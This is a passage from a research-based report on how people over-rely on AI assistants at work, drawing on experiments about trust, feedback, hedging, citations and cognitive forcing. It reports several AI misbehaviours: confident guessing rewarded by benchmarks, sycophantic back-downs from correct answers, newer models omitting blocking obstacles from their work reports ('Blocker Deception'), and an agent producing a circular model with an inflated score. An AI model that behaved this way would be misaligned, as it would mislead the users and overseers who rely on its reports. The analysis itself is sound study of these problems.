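Dell'Acqua's recruiters come closest to the pattern. By the same rough arithmetic as before, they accepted wrong advice on about 1 application in 100 with the 75% accurate tool and about 7 in 100 with the 85% accurate tool. The lower figure is hard to believe, because it implies that recruiters who got 72% of decisions right on their own rejected about 95% of the wrong recommendations. The calculation also depends on the tools' exact accuracy, which Dell'Acqua gives only approximately. Total mistakes hardly differed between the groups, because recruiters with the worse tool also rejected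 more good advice.

The results of Shaw and Nave and of Liu and colleagues suggest that many people catch few of a chatbot's errors. Neither study compared a chatbot that is often wrong with one that seldom is, so they can't show whether people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. But where people already catch few errors, a more accurate assistant can help even if they stop checking. If caseworkers catch only 20% of errors when 10% of letters are wrong, 8% of letters go out with an undetected error. If the error rate drops to 3%, only 3% go out wrong even if the caseworkers stop checking altogether. A better assistant would help an office like this more than it would help an office that checks carefully, because its staff do little useful checking that they could stop doing.

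## Does experience bring people's trust into line with the tool's accuracy?

Simon Price of HMRC argued that using Copilot is a skill that takes time to develop. If so, a caseworker who checks too little in her first month might know by her sixth which drafts to doubt. But experiments published in November 2026 suggest that people adjust their reliance on an assistant to match its track record only if somebody tells them which of its answers were wrong.

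### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with similar tasks. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. The questions were hard to answer by intuition. One was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. Participants got only about half of the questions right.

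Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. The adviser was usually an AI assistant, and the researchers had decided in advance which answer it would argue for. On the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for the right answer twice. On the fifth question the assistant always disagreed with the person's first answer, so the share of people who switched to its answer showed how much they relied on it by then. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the others got no feedback.

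| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Switched to helpful assistant's answer | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One they were sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One they were sure of and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | One they were sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

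With feedback, people relied much more on an assistant that had been right. Without feedback, they followed an assistant that had been wrong all four times about as readily as one that had never been wrong. In the third experiment, the assistant that had been wrong even did ten points better, though that difference could easily be chance. This experiment gives the best evidence of the four on feedback because it randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, whereas the first two took place at different times with different people.

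In the third experiment, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, and everyone had started with the right one, so the 67% who switched all made a mistake. This group, which had feedback and a helpful assistant, therefore had a relative self-reliance (RSR) of only 0.33, against 0.79 for the group with the unhelpful assistant. Without feedback, 38% of those with a helpful assistant made the same mistake. Feedback helped people resist a bad assistant's wrong advice, but it also made them more likely to accept a good assistant's first wrong answer.

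Their decision to give way when the assistant disagreed a third time was reasonable, given what they knew. They had confidently answered two of the first four questions wrong, and each time the feedback showed that the assistant had been right to disagree. But a track record describes the assistant's overall accuracy, and a caseworker has to judge each letter individually. Feedback showing that Copilot is excellent on average may make her less likely to catch a draft it gets wrong, much as complacency does.

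### Trust that starts high

Most people deferred to the assistant from the beginning, although Jones and his colleagues had expected them to be wary until it had proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online received advice from either an AI system or a human. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, people switched to the AI system's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. They had no record of either adviser's accuracy, and the instructions had warned them that the adviser might be wrong.

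After four correct answers, the figure for the AI system was 90%, which was not a significant rise. After a mixed record, it was 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in these assistants but do not gain it. That is slightly too strong, because the first-question figure came mostly from cases in which the assistant was arguing for the truth. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, a helpful record raised the share from 74% to 90%. So people can gain some trust, but only a little, because they start with so much.

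People without feedback still caught some errors. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had rejected several false answers were no more sceptical on the fifth question. Similarly, a caseworker could correct a false deadline in one letter and then read the next letter no more closely than before.

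People who notice that an assistant is bad don't necessarily rely on it less, either. In the first experiment, people with the unhelpful assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and 61% still adopted its last answer. But the researchers had chosen a question each person was very unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

The experiments differed greatly from office work. The first three used undergraduates at one American university, who earned nothing extra for right answers, and the fourth had no comparison group without feedback. Participants had at most five conversations, which averaged little more than a minute in the first experiment. The models were told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to produce false information, so they defended their errors harder than Copilot is likely to defend a wrong date in a draft. When the third experiment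 replaced the conversation with a single line stating an answer, only 16–19% of people without feedback switched. People might also learn things over months of use that they can't learn from five questions.

Some earlier research found that people can judge advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger in which people used numerical advice to guess the years of historical events. Anyone who sees an adviser date the US constitution to 1450 has reason to doubt that adviser. In casework, a tax bill of £4 million for a hairdresser would be a similarly obvious error. But an appeal deadline of 30 days can look plausible even when the rule allows a different period.

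### Which tasks reveal the right answer?

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life can be late, hard to interpret or missing. How much feedback a worker gets depends mainly on the task.

| Task for the assistant | How an error comes to light | When |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A test fails | Within minutes |
| Adding up a column of payments | The total doesn't match the ledger | The same day |
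| Summarising a meeting | Someone who was there objects | Within days |
| Drafting a letter with an appeal deadline | The taxpayer or an adviser complains | Months later, if at all |
| Summarising a 120-page file | Someone compares it with the file | Usually never |

Programmers are therefore in the best position to learn when to rely on an assistant, and much of the research on experienced users is about them. But code can run and still be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants could use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot as an agent. The data contained no record of who had left, and the participants were told this in the instructions.

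Left to itself, the agent filled the gap by making up a measure of leaving from the same figures it then used to predict it. The model's accuracy score of about 90% or more was therefore meaningless. Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. They would have known something was wrong if a test had failed, but instead they got a high score that looked like feedback but didn't show whether the model worked.

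The feedback caseworkers do get is also lopsided. Taxpayers complain about errors that cost them money and have less reason to mention errors in their favour. Caseworkers almost never learn that a draft they rejected was good.

### Giving up after one mistake

The best-known research on trust in algorithms seems to contradict Jones and colleagues. In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Some of the experiments involved predicting how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

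Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in "Algorithm Appreciation" (2019). Their participants made numerical estimates and then received advice, which they weighted more heavily when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The two results are compatible. Dietvorst's participants turned away from the model after seeing how its forecasts turned out, while Logg's participants mostly had no such record. Jones and colleagues found both patterns, with high reliance at first and a sharp drop once people learned of errors. But their participants didn't turn against the AI system in particular. After two right answers and two wrong ones, 55% still followed it, against 45% for a human adviser with the same record. The gap could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that people judge a chatbot's errors more harshly than a person's. People may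 have become used to AI tools making mistakes since 2015, or a chatbot may regain trust after an error by arguing its case, which a bare forecast can't do.

Feedback can also reduce people's trust too much, leading them to abandon an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose an assistant gets 2% of letters wrong and a caseworker working alone gets 5% wrong. If she notices every error and stops using the assistant after the first one, there is an 87% chance that she will stop within 100 letters, and she will make more mistakes from then on. She is also unlikely to change her mind, because she no longer sees the assistant's correct drafts.

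### Does expertise help?

People who know the subject need less feedback, because they can recognise a wrong answer themselves. Jones and colleagues found some support for this. People who were sure of a correct answer were harder to talk out of it. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. How much people said they knew about physics, logic or probability did not predict whether they would resist a false argument. Only 3% called their knowledge advanced, though, so this result is weak evidence about experts.

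Ma and colleagues classed eight of their 20 professionals as experts in data science, and asked all 20 afterwards to explain the model they had just produced. The experts scored 51% on average and the others 22%. Only two people, both experts, recognised that their model was circular. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the three knew enough to find the flaw, but he had passed the whole job to the AI agent, looked at none of its intermediate steps and run out of time before he could review the result.

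The notebooks of people who understood their work well were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for everyone else. They had only half an hour for a task that the company had given to job applicants as a take-home test with several days to finish. But offices have deadlines too, and an expert who checks everything and delivers a third of the report hasn't served her employer well. The slower work scored higher for validity, 62% against 51%, but the difference was not significant in so small a group, so it is uncertain whether the work was better.

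Participants' trust in the agent had little connection with the quality of the result. Those who had said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it finished more confident in their work, with a correlation of 0.68, but graders did not find that work significantly more complete or more valid. The study had 20 participants from one company, so the finding needs to be tested again before it is used to set policy.

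Experts can also be swayed where no single answer is correct. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports the company's randomised trial of fifty professional analysts, who carried out a realistic statistical analysis with its coding agent, Claude Code. They chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. The researchers had picked that option at random, so its merits alone can't explain the analysts' choices. Following the agent in such cases isn't necessarily an error, since several choices may be defensible. But no later outcome will show an analyst that she should have chosen differently, so she can't learn from experience how far to trust the agent on these choices.

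Expertise can also lead people to rely too little on a tool. Logg and her colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters also overruled a perfect tool more often than novices did.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Records of real use avoid some of the problems of short experiments. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people supervise Claude Code, which by default asked for permission before each action. Users can switch this off and let the agent act without asking. Blockchain News reported that new users did so throughout about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had completed around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared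 with 5%.

These users may have learned to supervise better, watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it went wrong instead of approving every small step. The figures are consistent with that, but the change of setting alone would also lead to some increase in interruptions. A person who approves each action can refuse a bad one when it comes up, whereas a person who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt. The technology site The Decoder played down the increase, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

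Anthropic describes the gradual shift as a steady accumulation of trust, but acknowledges that some people may just be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026). People who found the agent unreliable had probably also stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. Later figures will be even harder to interpret because most plans no longer start with manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

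To show that people's trust matches the agent's accuracy, the records would need to include whether the agent was wrong when people interrupted it and right when they let it run. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns at random is no better calibrated than a beginner who interrupts 5%.

### Why use can rise while trust falls

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them each year. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72% to 60%. In 2025, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI output and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The most experienced developers were the most sceptical, and 20% of them "highly"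 distrusted the output's accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

The fall in trust is hard to measure exactly. Stack Overflow has given three figures for the share who trusted AI accuracy in 2025 (29%, 31% and 33%), and it warns that a neutral option it added that year shifted some of the answers. The new option probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because on a separate question about whether people liked the tools, unfavourable views rose from 6.4% to 20.4%.

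Use of a tool can rise while trust among its users falls, even if nobody changes their opinion, because the first people to adopt it tend to be enthusiasts. If 40 people in an office use an assistant and 30 of them trust it, trust among users is 75%. If another 40 people later start using it and only 12 of them trust it, use has doubled but trust among users has fallen to 53%.

People can also benefit from a tool they distrust if its errors are quick to catch. Say a developer needs 30 minutes to write a function, or 5 minutes to have an assistant write it and run the tests. If 40% of the assistant's attempts fail the tests and she then writes the function herself, she spends 17 minutes on average (5 + 0.4 × 30), saving 13 minutes. It would be reasonable for her both to use the assistant every day and to say in a survey that she doesn't trust its accuracy. Others may use a tool they doubt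 because their manager expects it or they can't meet a deadline without it.

A smaller survey of 119 software practitioners in 17 countries also found cautious but heavy use (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*). Most would not put AI-written code into a live system without human review. Yet about half said they often turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, though senior staff did so less than others. A clear majority reported often relying on the model instead of dealing with coworkers or attending meetings. The sample isn't representative, and people's accounts of their own checking are weak evidence. But if the accounts are accurate, some of these developers are giving up the chance for a colleague to point out that the assistant has misunderstood a problem.

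The decline stopped in the latest Stack Overflow survey, where favourable views edged up to 62%, and to 71% among people who use AI daily (Stack Overflow, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). The survey's trust figures can't be compared directly with the previous year's, because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow's results page (2026) announces that more than 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but the 87% includes everyone who trusts AI for low-risk tasks only, and many of those people could have ticked "distrust" a year earlier.

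The new answer options are more informative than the old ones because they cover when people trust the output, not just how much. Of the 14,304 who replied, 48% trust the output when they can easily verify it, 16% trust it for low-risk work only, 16% for many tasks but not important decisions, and 7% for important decisions too, while 12% don't trust it for most work. Nearly half of these developers therefore describe something close to calibrated trust, and they can run tests to check the output. A caseworker who applied the same standard to Copilot could trust a list of links she can open, but hardly ever a summary of a long file.

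## How does the assistant's own behaviour affect how far people rely on it?

A caseworker who seldom hears which of an assistant's drafts were wrong can still judge each draft by its wording. If the assistant declined the questions it couldn't answer correctly and marked the doubtful answers, she would know which answers to check before a taxpayer complained. Assistants do some of this, but the usual ways of training and testing them discourage it.

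### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a leading language model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was rare in or missing from its training text. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has only been trained to imitate the text should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

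Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many remain because the tests used to compare models reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

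They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and they did not test it by training one model with penalties for wrong answers and another without. It also applies to assistants that search before answering, such as Copilot, because when the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better than a blank under right-or-wrong marking.

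### From 4% to 59%

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a set of hard factual questions to measure guessing. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that, at its launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

A year later, the leading models had diverged widely on Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate". Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

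Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all the responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer, so neither figure is an overall error rate. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, got 58% of the questions right and had a rate of 11%. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, which is 4.6% of all the questions, or about one in 22.

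| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 79 | 12 | 13% |

Some of the figures for the two Claude models are approximate because they have to be worked out from the firm's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 for accuracy, so it must have got between 12% and 21% of the questions wrong.

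The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to use an answer. Fable 5.2 guesses slightly more often than Opus 5.5 when it can't answer correctly, but it does better on this measure because it can answer more of the questions. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If answers are quick to check, Fable 5.2 is a good choice because it gets 79 right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2 and Carbon both score about 43 points, Argon scores 42 and Opus 5.5 scores only 14.

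Gaps this wide between capable models suggest that frequent guessing is avoidable. The rate also varies with a model's settings. Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. But these are difficult questions that test recall, and an assistant that searches an employer's documents faces a different task, so the rates don't predict how often Copilot would get an appeal deadline wrong.

The term "hallucination rate" can also mislead buyers, because OpenAI and Artificial Analysis use it for different measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, within hours, as 2%. Artificial Analysis gives the same model 50%. An employer comparing products should ask what each percentage is a percentage of.

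Test makers have begun to give marks for not hallucinating. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) uses to rank models, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% and not hallucinating for 5%. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right and declines the rest earns 6 + 5 = 11 of those 15 points. If it guessed on the other 40 and got four right, it would earn 6.4 for accuracy and nothing for not hallucinating. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the high ranking of Google's Argon partly to a lower hallucination rate. The incentive is still small, though. GPT-6.2 Astra lost only about three points out of 100 for a hallucination rate of 59%, and it came second overall.

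### Does it help if the answer expresses doubt?

An assistant can also express doubt while still answering. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in "I'm Not Sure, But..." (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person doubt, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

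First-person doubt therefore reduced over-reliance, at least on these questions. But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify* that the doubt didn't make the search engine worth using, because people without AI help were even more accurate.

Research on general warnings supports the common objection that people learn to ignore an assistant that hedges constantly. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, advice about checking sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. In "To Rely or Not to Rely?" (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested a disclaimer, indirect answers and highlighting of uncertain words. These measures reduced over-reliance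 but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also rejected good advice.

A hedge is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong. If the assistant hedges all 100, a hedged answer still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the worker has learned nothing. If it hedges 20, including eight of the wrong ones, a hedged answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one 2.5%. In the earlier example, where a check costs £3 and finds 70% of errors, and each error costs £50, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 8.6%, so the worker should check the 20 hedged answers and send the other 80 unchecked.

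So the objection is strong against hedging every answer but weak against selective hedging. Selective hedging, however, requires the assistant to recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were not noticeably better at identifying their own wrong answers to research questions. Hedges placed at random would be worse than none, because eight of the ten wrong answers would typically carry no hedge, and a worker who had learned to treat a missing hedge as a good sign would send them unchecked.

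Some evidence suggests that selective wording can work. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in one experiment, matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how sure people were and how accurate the model was. They also report that people changed their behaviour when an answer stated that no data existed on the question, but they doubt that an organisation's assistant would produce such statements unprompted. Experiments like Kim's last only a few questions, so they can't show whether a caseworker would still notice a hedge in her third month of using the assistant.

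### Explanations and sources

In "Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models" (2025), Kim and a different group of colleagues tested how explanations affected reliance among 308 people answering factual questions. Explanations led people to rely more on wrong answers, as mentioned earlier, and also on right ones. Sources and contradictions within an explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers.

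Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. Contradictions in an assistant's answers can alert readers to possible errors. If a developer trains a model to write more smoothly without making it more accurate, readers lose one of the few clues they had that an answer might be wrong.

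Explanations can still save time. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked factual claims either with ChatGPT's help or by reading Wikipedia passages. The ChatGPT group was faster and about as accurate overall, but did worse when ChatGPT's explanations were wrong. If a tool is nearly always right, the time saved could outweigh those errors.

The benefit of citing sources depends on people opening them, because citations can reassure even readers who never do. In "Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses" (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even if the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

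Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people visited. Every answer from their chatbot included working links, but only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened came from those links. Many participants checked answers using the search button next to the chatbot instead. Opening more web pages did not predict better answers, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources disagree. Simon Price of HMRC was right that readers can check Copilot's citations, but that is little evidence of how often they do.

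### A friendly tone

The same experiment was mainly about warmth. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each after seeing a chatbot's answer, and the chatbot was right on three. For half of the participants, the researchers had the chatbot rewrite its answers in a warm style without changing the facts. The warm versions added emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further.

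In a study by Yazan and colleagues, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a chatbot, whether its answers were right or wrong. The difference from a neutral chatbot was statistically significant for wrong answers (p = 0.030) and just short of significance for right ones (p = 0.057). The researchers conclude that warmth increases over-reliance by making people agree with wrong answers. Since the two effects were almost the same size, the more natural reading is that warmth made people agree more with all answers. The evidence even for that is weak, because the effect across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077).

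Warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right, or on whether they checked the chatbot's answers. People could accept more wrong answers from the chatbot without doing measurably worse because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily choose another wrong one. The difference in warmth was also fairly small, as participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, against 5.7 for the warm one.

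People's own habits mattered far more than how cheerful the assistant was. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Toning down a cheerful assistant is easy and probably harmless, but it won't get people who never check its answers to start checking.

### Agreeing with the user

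If a caseworker asks Copilot whether it is sure about a correct 30-day deadline, and it apologises and offers a different one, her question has led to an error. In "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that assistants of the time often backed down from correct answers in this way. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that matched their views to a correct one, so developers who train models on people's ratings can end up rewarding agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users, and partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

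Experiments disagree on whether flattery makes people trust an assistant more. In "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. People trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. María Victoria Carro found the opposite in "Flattering to Deceive" (2024), where 100 people answered questions with either ordinary ChatGPT or a version built to agree with them. Those with the agreeable version trusted it less and were less likely to keep using it when they had the choice. Flattery may reduce trust only when people can detect it, since Carro's participants could look up the facts but people can't look up who is right in a personal conflict.

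Neither experiment measured how agreement affects over-reliance on office tasks. An assistant that agrees too readily does much of its harm by failing to correct mistakes, and the standard measures would miss this because they cover only disagreements. Asha, the caseworker in the earlier example, got 70 of 100 claims right alone and 79 with an assistant that disagreed with her on 30. If the assistant had confirmed all her answers, she would still have got 70 right, but she would have accepted 30 wrong outputs instead of 16, and both reliance ratios would be impossible to calculate.

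### When an agent reports on its own work

A worker who uses an agent may see only a short report of what it did. Suppose a caseworker asks an agent to go through a taxpayer's six letters and update his record, but one letter is a scan that the agent can't open. If the report mentions this, she can read the letter herself in two minutes, but otherwise she has no reason to check.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Whether or not a program can deceive anyone, a person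 who reads a report with such an omission may wrongly believe that nothing blocked the work.

Artificial Analysis found a related fault in GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about code because it more often left out key facts. A newer model can therefore do more of the work but give a worse account of what it has done.

The cause may be the one that Kalai and colleagues describe. If developers reward a model for work that looks finished, an honest account of a missing file earns no reward. OpenAI's results don't establish this, but they do show that the omissions can be substantially reduced by instructions, which the company added to its coding agent, Codex. An employer who buys a different product built on the same model can't assume that the supplier has added similar instructions. The employer could test the product by hiding a file, giving the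 agent a task that needs it, and checking whether the agent's report mentions that the file was missing.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how they want their models to behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should be calibrated, meaning its answers should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says Claude should meet the standards of a good professional, which include being honest about what it did, what it didn't do and any mistakes it made. The constitution also counts needless caveats as a fault.

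In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In later versions, OpenAI asks the model to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does, and to avoid flattery.

The evidence that models comply is mixed. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had cut flattering replies from 14.5% to under 6% in the company's own tests, which were designed to provoke them. This is real progress, but OpenAI also found that newer models were worse at mentioning obstacles, which any standard of honest reporting would cover.

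The hallucination rates are harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and OpenAI's original ranking puts any wrong answer below no answer. But there is no way to know in advance which guesses will be wrong, and the ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than none. Without that number, we can't determine whether a model that answers whenever it has a 40% chance of being right complies with the ranking. The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose would set the number, and outsiders could then test for compliance.

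Healthy reliance is even less clearly defined. The Model Spec's passage on reliance, which OpenAI added in late 2025, is mainly about emotional dependence and isolation. Anthropic's constitution is more relevant to office work. It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. That test is sensible when the user bears the consequences, but at work someone else may bear them. A caseworker with a backlog might endorse, on reflection, never looking up another deadline, and a taxpayer could then lose an appeal because the assistant got one wrong.

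## Which ways of working make people catch more errors?

HMRC can't retrain the model behind Copilot, but it can decide how staff work with the drafts. It could ask caseworkers for their own answer first, teach them where the assistant fails, make its claims easier to look up, plant errors, or check a sample of letters. Several of these measures have reduced over-reliance in laboratory studies. That isn't enough to recommend them, because people who become less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, will also accept fewer wrong ones.

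### Rejecting more or judging better

The experiment by Bo and colleagues mentioned earlier shows how this can happen. They gave 400 people recruited online hard logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants answered before and after seeing a language model's advice, which was right half the time. Some saw plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the model's least certain words highlighted, or without a stated conclusion, and had to work out which answer the argument supported. The table covers the cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

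| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without a stated conclusion | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Highlighting mostly made them reject more advice, both right and wrong. Whether that helps depends on how often the advice is right. If the assistant contradicts a worker 100 times and is right in 80 of those cases, the rates in the table imply that she makes about 62 good decisions with plain advice (53 right answers accepted and 9 wrong ones rejected) and only 54 with highlighting. If the advice is right in 50 cases, as in the experiment, she makes 57 good decisions with highlighting and 55 without it. A change can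 therefore look mildly useful in a laboratory and do harm in an office where the assistant is right more often. The drop in following right advice could be due to chance, though, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

The reminder's success is surprising because general warnings have done little in other experiments. Each person answered only two logic questions, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing the reminder if it is always shown. On a second task, estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, none of the three changes improved appropriate reliance.

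Psychologists measure these two effects separately. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes a wrong draft from a right one. The criterion is how much evidence of a fault they need before they reject a draft. An employer mainly wants better sensitivity, but a stricter reader is also useful where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary correction.

### Answering before seeing the advice

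Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

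When the AI's advice was wrong, these forcing steps cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Without any AI advice, people found it 49% of the time, so the steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

Across all questions, people with a forcing step found the right ingredient 57% of the time, and people without one 56%. Those with a forcing step did much better on the quarter of questions where the advice was wrong, so they must have done worse on the rest, with roughly 67% correct against 72%. There were no significant differences among the three steps, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting.

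The forcing steps also made the system seem more complex, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them. People tended to handle wrong advice worst when they liked and trusted the system most. In a different experiment with 373 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

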